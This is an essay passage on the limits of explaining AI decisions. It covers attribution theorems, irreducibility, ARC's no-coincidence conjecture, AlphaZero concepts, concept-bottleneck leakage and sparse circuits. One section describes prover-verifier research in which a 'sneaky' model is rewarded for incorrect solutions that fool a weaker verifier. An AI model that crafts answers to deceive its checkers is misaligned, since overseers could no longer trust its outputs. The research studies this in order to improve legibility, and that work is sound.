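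*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the scores from any method that meets both conditions may be no better than random guessing at showing what happens when an input changes. Suppose a lender requires 7 points, and an applicant in income band 4 gets 6. The baseline is an applicant in band 0, who gets 2. If income is the only input, its score has to be 6 − 2 = +4. One model might give an extra point for each band, so band 5 would get her the loan. Another might rise to 8 points in band 3 and then lose two per band, so band 5 would leave her with 4. Income's score is +4 in both models, so she can't tell from it whether a higher income would help.

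The general proof works the same way. For any model, one can find another that behaves in the opposite way near the applicant's case, then adjust it elsewhere until the two models' scores match. This requires inputs that vary continuously, a baseline that includes cases outside the range the user is asking about, and a class of models flexible enough to contain both versions. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. Suppose, under these conditions, someone uses the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. The lowest chance of being right among models with one behaviour and the lowest chance among models with the other add up to at most 100%, the total a coin toss would give.

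A company only has to deal with the model it trained, not every possible model, so the theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at small changes, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The image results are less worrying than they seem because the tests covered single pixels, and few people want to know the effect of a single pixel.

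Scores for groups of inputs may be more useful than scores for single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-input scores fail even on very simple functions in which one group of inputs belongs together, and gives a positive result for group scores. Group scores would help with the bank that flags a payment when the card and the shop come from different countries, because the decision depends on whether the two countries match.

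The impossibility proof does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. If the question is about a small enough change, the gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls at that point, gives the right answer. And anyone who can run the model can try the change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output can't change faster than the inputs. For ten inputs that vary together, roughly 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but by the same formula five are enough for a single input, so a loan applicant's question about her income takes only a few runs to answer.

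### Computations with no shortcut

All these methods assume there is something simpler to find than the computation itself. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that in trained systems there often isn't. His argument rests on computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn a process's result is to go through its steps. By contrast, astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without following it day by day.

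Wolfram's examples are grids of black and white cells in which simple rules determine each row from the one above. He let a program choose which of two rules to use at each position and set it a target, such as a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. The program made random changes, one position at a time, and kept every change that didn't make the result worse. It reached the target, but different runs produced different grids, and most had no mechanism that he could identify. A person could construct a simple solution by placing the second rule at one well-chosen position, but the program normally didn't find it. Wolfram concludes that trained systems just "happen to work". He compares them to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no further explanation. He thinks people would lose much of the power of machine learning if they insisted on understandable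 systems.

This is a good warning against assuming that every trained system contains a tidy mechanism, but the evidence is limited. Wolfram observes that the processes in his grids look complicated and expects them to be irreducible, but he doesn't prove that they are. Most of the grids came from random changes, whereas engineers train neural networks by working out which way each weight should move. When he tried a rough equivalent on one problem, starting from a uniform grid and always making the most helpful change, he got what he calls a "mechanical" solution, but the same approach got stuck on a harder problem.

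Yudkowsky and Soares use the regularity of what networks do to argue that intelligence is understandable. That regularity also counts against the strongest version of Wolfram's conclusion. Wolfram trained one set of grids to compute a function that jumps between fixed values. The grids look jumbled, but the function briefly and almost exactly describes their output for the kind of input they were trained on. When he tried every other possible input, the most common result was a blank row, and the next most common were two of the function's values. So the regularity extended beyond the training examples, though not reliably.

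A process without shortcuts can also produce decisions with short reasons. A lender might refuse everyone with more than three missed payments and decide the remaining cases by running an irreducible process for a thousand steps. The rule gives a simple, faithful explanation for refusing an applicant with four missed payments, but there may be no better explanation than the full trace for an applicant with two. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, and doubts only that they will coincide with what people care about. The Othello network's record of the board was at least one useful pocket. How much of a language model is reducible in this way is an empirical question.

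### Must every surprising property have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical AI safety research, starts from nearly the opposite intuition. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Eric Neyman (2025), proposes a precise version of this idea for circuits.

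The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn one string of 3*n* binary digits into another and never give two inputs the same output. Some of these circuits have a property called P, which means that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checking program that takes a circuit and an "advice string" and meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes the program accept, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

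Property P would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is around 1 in 10^445. Yet a circuit that flips every digit has the property, because zeros at the end always become ones. The advice string for this circuit could simply be a note that it flips every digit. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has some feature that reveals the property in a similar way.

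Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Neyman thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are probably too weak to prove it. He chose 99% because if the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. He also reports experiments with small reversible circuits in which the structure behind the property was obvious. This is only mild support, since small circuits leave little room for hidden structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. That makes the conjecture more important, but it isn't evidence for or against it.

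The principle allows for some oddities that have no explanation. Jacob Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, points out that a ten-bit description can pick out any of about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by accident, and nobody should expect a reason for each. Likewise, a network that makes millions of decisions will produce some strange results that have no explanation beyond the details of its weights.

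Even if the conjecture is true, an advice string may not be a reason that anyone can follow. Neyman thinks the string might need to be only slightly longer than the circuit's description, but for a network with a trillion weights that could still mean trillions of symbols. The conjecture also doesn't limit how long it would take to find the string. And the string needn't prove that a circuit has property P. It is evidence that the property is plausible, which is weaker than a sufficient reason. For example, a circuit that leaves the first *n* digits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having property P. Since the checking program must accept every circuit that has the property, it may also have to accept many similar ones that don't.

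The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to notice when a network produces a normal-looking output by an abnormal route, or to estimate the risk of a very rare failure. It doesn't look for explanations that people can understand, because it thinks assuming that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable is unsafe. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, the organisation might lose faith that neural networks can be explained even in a way that computers can use.

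In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling would reveal. A method that met this goal might use a network's weights to estimate how often the network makes exceptions like the one for the small district, which the auditor's 500 cases would probably have missed. The lender could then see that something was wrong, but someone would still have to find out that the reason was the applicants' address.

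## Reasons that use concepts people lack

If somebody finds that a network refuses applicants from one district, they can explain this in a single sentence, because everyone knows what an address is. But a network may sort applicants by a pattern that people have no word or concept for. Engineers could find the internal state that tracks the pattern, alter it, and watch the decisions change. "State 4,127 was high" would then be a faithful explanation of a refusal, but neither the applicant nor the engineers would understand it.

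### Closed concepts and slow ones

In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't, and a person may be able to grasp properties that a monkey can't. McGinn argues that people are cognitively closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. They know consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and they know the brain by studying its tissue, which doesn't reveal consciousness. He thinks no concept formed from either source could connect the two.

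The strong form of the objection to explainable minds is that some of a machine's concepts may be closed to people in this sense. McGinn's argument doesn't transfer easily to machines, because it depends on a property that people can't access, whereas they can read every number in a network and run it on any input. But access may not be enough to understand a concept. Noam Chomsky gives the example of a rat in a maze where the correct turns follow the prime numbers. The rat can explore the whole maze, but Chomsky expects it will never learn the rule.

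Unlike the rat, people can write things down and reason about what they can't imagine. Nobody can picture a space with seven dimensions, but students learn to calculate distances in one. If understanding an explanation means being able to do something new with it, this counts as understanding. The strong form of the claim, that people can never learn some concepts, is also nearly impossible to confirm. If a hundred people fail to learn a concept in a year, they may be unable to learn it, or they may need more time.

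The weak form of the claim is only that the concepts would take too long to learn. If a decision depends on 1,000 unfamiliar concepts and each takes a week, a person would need about 20 years to learn them all, so the explanation would be useless to nearly everyone.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. The match may be only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the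 centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. Those deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold familiar ones in a form that the measurement missed.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that don't appear in human games and an attempt to teach them to people. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. For each position, the search finds the line it rates best and others it rates lower. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of the network, that combine the activations into a single score. They then used a computer to look for weights, most of them zero, that score the best line at least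 as high as a worse line at every step.

Suppose a layer had only two neurons, and the best line produced the activations (3, 1) while a worse line produced (1, 1). Weighting the first neuron by 1 and the second by 0 gives the lines scores of 3 and 1, so whatever the first neuron responds to is a candidate concept. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the comparison. They didn't have to name a concept in advance in either case.

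"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" searched for advanced concepts using positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. It also focused on two layers where activations varied more across AlphaZero's games than across grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games.

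Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

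The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than two candidates in 100 passed both filters. A concept could pass the second filter and still be known to people, since players may understand things that rarely show up in their games.

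Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the teaching experiment. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, generally four puzzles per concept, and tried to find the best move in each. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no verbal explanation, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

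| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth gain as 6 points, but the counts work out to 9. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

One of the puzzles shows how unusual the ideas were. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White gave up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. The sacrifice works only because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. Without that weakness, White would be losing.

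That explanation uses only ordinary chess terms. The concept the puzzle shares with the others in its group is much harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and prevent the opponent's plans, but they warn that this may not capture its depth. So a single decision may have a reason in familiar terms even if nobody can name the general concept behind it. As with Deep Blue, though, a reason why a move is good may not be the reason the machine played it.

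### What four grandmasters can show

The experiment is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much chance could move the average, and 0.12 is too small to fit these counts. If the 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below, the standard error is at least 0.32. A simpler check is to leave out the three concepts with no change. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the other ten would be gains about 5% of the time.

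The researchers also had no control group of grandmasters, though they did compare the early version of AlphaZero with one trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, but point out that players this strong already do. A better test would be to teach a grandmaster one concept and then set puzzles on that concept and another one. If scores rose equally on both, the grandmaster probably hadn't learned the concept itself.

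Even a perfect control wouldn't settle the objection, because the first filter removed concepts that another version of AlphaZero couldn't learn quickly. Some of those were probably useless, but the filter would also have removed any that were valuable and very hard to teach. The study is therefore evidence that some of the best chess players alive can learn some concepts missing from human games, not that people can learn every concept a machine uses.

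### When two minds must share a concept

Sometimes two minds have the same concept without any teaching. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observations but may explain them by different hidden quantities, called latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is.

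Suppose there are two types of borrower, and nobody can observe a borrower's type directly. Reliable borrowers have a 1% chance of missing each payment and unreliable ones a 20% chance, independently of their other payments. Each borrower owes 100 payments on one loan and then 100 on another. Alice's latent is the borrower's type, and it satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once she knows the type, the record of one loan gives her no further information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that she can infer the type from either record alone. Redundancy holds almost perfectly here, because a reliable borrower will miss about one payment in 100 and an unreliable one about 20. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions natural.

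Bob may never have thought of dividing borrowers into types. But his latent has to account for why people who miss many payments on one loan also tend to miss many on the other, so it must contain whatever information the two records share. That information includes the borrower's type, because each record reveals the type. Alice can therefore work out the type from Bob's latent with very little uncertainty.

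The guarantee disappears if each loan has only a single payment. An unreliable borrower makes that payment 80% of the time, so one payment reveals little about the borrower's type. Bob could use the first payment as his latent and predict the second as well as anyone who had seen the first, but nobody could recover the type from that latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, without further assumptions, only natural latents guarantee a translation, and some sets of observations have no natural latent.

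The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible combination of the observations, that they divide the observations into parts in the same way, and that each one's latents fully account for the connections between the parts. The first assumption is a serious limitation here. A lender may use a network because it predicts defaults better than people do, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what the network has learned that people haven't. It could still apply to other observations for which the network and people make the same predictions. Even then, it shows only that a translation exists, and the calculation could be far too long for a person to follow.

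### Checking a proof without understanding it

If people can't learn a machine's concepts, they may still be able to check its conclusions. Mathematicians can do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can verify every step. But verification doesn't always bring understanding. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A computer can verify this by algebra. People are more likely to see why it is true if they imagine a square of tiles and notice that adding one row and one column to make the next square takes the next odd number of tiles. A long proof can pass the computer's check without anyone finding a picture like this.

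On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had been written out in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, called OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematical results a first step in human understanding rather than the end of it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group had earlier said that mathematicians must be able to understand and verify such results before using them in research. Some mathematicians worry that checking the results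 could take far longer than producing them, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026).

OpenAI seems to accept that the manuscripts could be easier to read. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company plans to improve the exposition in future releases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability.

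An earlier result shows that a proof can pass a computer check and still await acceptance. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, said the problem had "apparently" been solved but that the proof still needed to be examined.

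Machine checking also depends on some human understanding. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they think it does. If the statement used a concept that nobody understood, they would know that something was true without knowing what. A verified proof also doesn't show how the model found the proof. That may not matter to a mathematician who mainly wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a refused applicant wants to know what produced her refusal.

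### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

A model can also learn to present its work so that a less capable reader can check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a large language model, the prover, together with a small one, the verifier, whose original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power.

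In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers then trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that did so. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the same tricks stopped working.

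In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution was correct until the last step, where it gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 75 for the father's age. Its arithmetic was correct, so a reader could spot the error only by going back to the question.

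The researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). When training included the verifier, people judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had at the start, but the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

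In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. They tried to avoid the loss by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their experiment with smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of the answers right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the original way. Kim and Lee note that this prover might have done better if it had worked through each problem before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

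When the solver and translator are separate, the translator's text may not give the solver's reasons. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, but it could reach that answer by an entirely different route, which would make its text a post hoc explanation. Kirchner and colleagues similarly want readers to be able to tell whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the model reasoned. The experiments also don't test the hardest version of the objection, because everyone who judged the solutions already had the concepts of school arithmetic.

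### Who has to understand the reasons

The strong form of the objection, that some machine concepts are closed to human minds, is possible but has no confirmed example. The weak form, that some concepts take people years to learn, is harder to dismiss. Suppose a lender's network relies on a spending pattern that an analyst needs two years to learn. A regulator could employ analysts with this training to check loan refusals against the network's internal states. People could then learn and check the network's reasons, but most applicants would have to trust the experts.

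The lender could still tell an applicant whether a higher income would have got her the loan, without explaining the spending pattern. But if the pattern determined the decision, she might have no way to check whether the network's assessment of her was wrong.

Designers could avoid this by allowing the network to use only concepts that applicants can learn in an hour. That would answer the objection for this one system, if the restriction held inside the network and the lender could accept any extra defaults.

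## Systems designed so that their decisions can be read

The oldest way to restrict a machine to concepts people know is to have people write them in. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. It had about 500 rules, which its builders worked out with specialists. Each rule had conditions, a conclusion, and a certainty factor, which was a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion.

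### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

Two simplified rules show how the program worked.

Rule A: If the bacteria are rod-shaped and gram-negative (they don't hold the violet dye in a standard laboratory test) and the patient's immune system is weak, then the bacteria are *Pseudomonas*, with certainty 0.6.

Rule B: If the patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system, then the patient's immune system is weak, with certainty 1.

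MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the bacteria, it would try Rule A. If the doctor had entered the shape and the dye result but nothing about the immune system, the program would turn to Rule B and ask whether the patient took the drugs mentioned in that rule. The doctor could answer or type WHY. MYCIN then printed Rule B and its current goal, which was to determine whether the patient's immune system was weak. Typing WHY again brought up Rule A, which needed that fact. HOW worked in the opposite direction. A doctor who asked how MYCIN had identified *Pseudomonas* got Rule A and the facts that satisfied it, and could then ask how the program had established each fact.

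MYCIN's explanations were faithful because it printed the same rules it had run. Doctors could also work out what would happen without a rule they distrusted. If one rule supported *Pseudomonas* with certainty 0.6 and another with certainty 0.5, the second closed half of the remaining gap to 1, so the total became 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Without the second rule, the total would be 0.6.

MYCIN also gave good advice. In a 1979 study by Victor Yu and colleagues, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Even so, MYCIN was never used routinely.

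MYCIN's rules often left out the reasons behind them. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, noticed that one rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The WHY command could only show the rule, because the program contained no information that tetracycline stains growing teeth. A doctor treating a child with a dangerous infection needs to know that, since treating the infection may matter more than avoiding stained teeth.

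Similar systems worked well in narrow fields, but they didn't grow into general ones. People had to supply every rule, and experts can't put much of what they know into words. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to say how to find one from the brightness of each pixel. Rules might also conflict, and the number of pairs to check rises from about 125,000 for 500 rules to about 50 million for 10,000. The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense. It grew to tens of millions of facts and rules over four decades but never handled anything close to the range of tasks that language models learned to do from text.

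### Rudin's case for small models

A computer can also learn readable rules from data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Elaine Angelino, Rudin and others wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of rules, trading accuracy against length. From the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

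- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Nothing outside the list affects the prediction, so the list explains it completely. For example, it predicts an arrest for anyone with five previous offences, whatever their age or sex. People can also see what they might object to, such as the different treatment of young men and young women.

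The list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found a similar tie on about 7,000 defendants from the same county. COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of them, and a linear classifier that used only age and the number of previous convictions was correct for 66.8%. Neither is very good, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been correct about 55% of the time. When nobody can predict an outcome well, an opaque model has little room to do better than a simple one.

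Rudin argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If a model gets 66% of 1,000 test cases right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 63% to 69%, so we can't tell from the data whether it is better than many other models. The larger and more varied this group of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read.

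The effect is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. For example, a model that must accurately give a million people's telephone numbers can't fit on a page. The effect also creates a problem for explanations. Two equally accurate models may reject the same loan applicant for different reasons, or only one may reject her, so the explanation she gets depends partly on which model the lender chose.

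*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model, and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque one. That doubt is reasonable when the inputs are facts people already understand, such as age and income. But a list of rules about the brightness of individual pixels would be unreadable, and rules for language would have to cover a huge number of facts about words and the world. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, also proposed interpretable models for images, but these still need a neural network to find features that people can recognise.

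### Forcing a decision through named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split prediction between two models. A neural network scores a picture on concepts that people have chosen, and a second model predicts the answer from those scores. They applied the method to 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to predict the species. They also used it to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. They report accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks.

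A person can read the reason for a prediction in the concept scores. If the system gives a high score to "blue wings" for a bird whose wings are grey, a person can correct the score and see whether the predicted species changes. The main drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training pictures as well as the species.

Unfortunately, a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a lender's system has one concept, "steady job". It learns from past decisions in which the only people who got loans had steady jobs and lived in the north of the city. Half of all applicants have steady jobs, and half of those with and without one live in the north. The two parts train together and settle on these scores, with approval for anything above 0.8:

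| Applicant | Score for "steady job" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job, lives in the north | 0.9 | Approve |
| Steady job, lives in the south | 0.7 | Refuse |
| No steady job | 0.1 | Refuse |

If we read any score above 0.5 as "yes", the system is right about whether each person's job is steady. But the score also reveals the district. A woman from the south who scores 0.7 might conclude that the lender doubts her job is steady. If she proves that it is and a clerk changes the score to 1, she gets the loan, which seems to confirm her conclusion. Yet the real reason was her address, and her neighbour with an equally steady job will also score 0.7.

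Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it classify a person as male. Leakage doesn't lower a system's accuracy, so it is easy to miss. The paper proposes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the scores. If the second is more accurate, the scores contain extra information. In the lender's case, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy using the scores but at most 75% using the true concept, because only half the people with steady jobs got loans.

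*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures the extra information directly. A quarter of the lender's applicants get loans, so the decision contains about 0.81 bits of information. Knowing whether someone has a steady job provides 0.31 bits, while the model's score for that concept provides all 0.81, so half a bit has leaked. A second measure covers how much each score reveals about the other concepts.

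### Remedies for leakage

According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage occurs when the second model receives graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Rounding the scores would turn both 0.9 and 0.7 into "yes", so the second model could no longer infer the district from them. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage remains even after rounding. For example, if the lender's system had a second concept, "owns a pet", the network could signal the district by answering "yes" for everyone in the north. That would be easier to detect, because many of the answers about pets would be wrong.

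*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc limit on information. It instead proposes penalizing the network during training for putting anything into a score beyond the concept itself. The paper also warns that a popular design, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, tends to leak more, though it can improve accuracy.

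*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared the leakage scores of four designs. The original design scored 0.052, the one with lists of numbers scored 0.098, and one that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts explain the decision. The comparison used one training run per design, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

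All these remedies can reduce accuracy. Without leakage, the lender's system is right about only 75% of its past decisions, because it lacks a concept that mattered. The lender could fix this by adding "lives in the north" to the list, where applicants and regulators would see it. For many tasks, though, nobody knows which concepts are missing. Some designs use a separate channel to carry information that the concepts don't capture. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that removing this channel can greatly reduce accuracy, but also counts the channel as a direct route for leakage.

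### Removing most of a network's connections

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts needed for ordinary text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) worked without one and tried to make the network's own connections readable. They used small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) it has read. Its layers read from these lists and add to them, and a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

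In an ordinary transformer, a typical neuron responds to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Gao and colleagues gave each neuron very few connections, so the network was less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

The models learned to predict the next token in Python code. After each ordinary adjustment of the weights, the training program kept the largest ones in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept every weight at first, then gradually reduced the share it kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

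The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks in which the model had to pick between two continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts that could do the task while everything else stayed frozen at its average value. One task was to close a piece of quoted text. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit works as follows:

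1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the model has to close the text, attention uses the first number to find the opening mark.
3. Attention copies the second number from that position to the current one.
4. A positive number makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative number makes it predict a single one.

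The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. It shows a mechanism and also something close to a reason, which is that the model predicted a double quotation mark at the end because it had represented the opening one as double. Across the tasks, the model maintained its performance when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits, but its performance was severely damaged when they froze the circuits instead.

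Another circuit passed a harder test. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough. Suppose two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, which is enough for two closing brackets. With the same brackets in a 40-token list, the average falls to 0.05. If this description of the circuit is right, the model will then wrongly use only one closing bracket. Gao and colleagues tried long lists and found this error in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too, so studying the readable model had taught people something about ordinary ones.

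The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when a few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

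People still have to do much of the reading. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. Even the bracket circuit depended on parts with more than 1,000 other connections, which they left out of their description. They were less sure about a circuit that tracks a variable's type. They write that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

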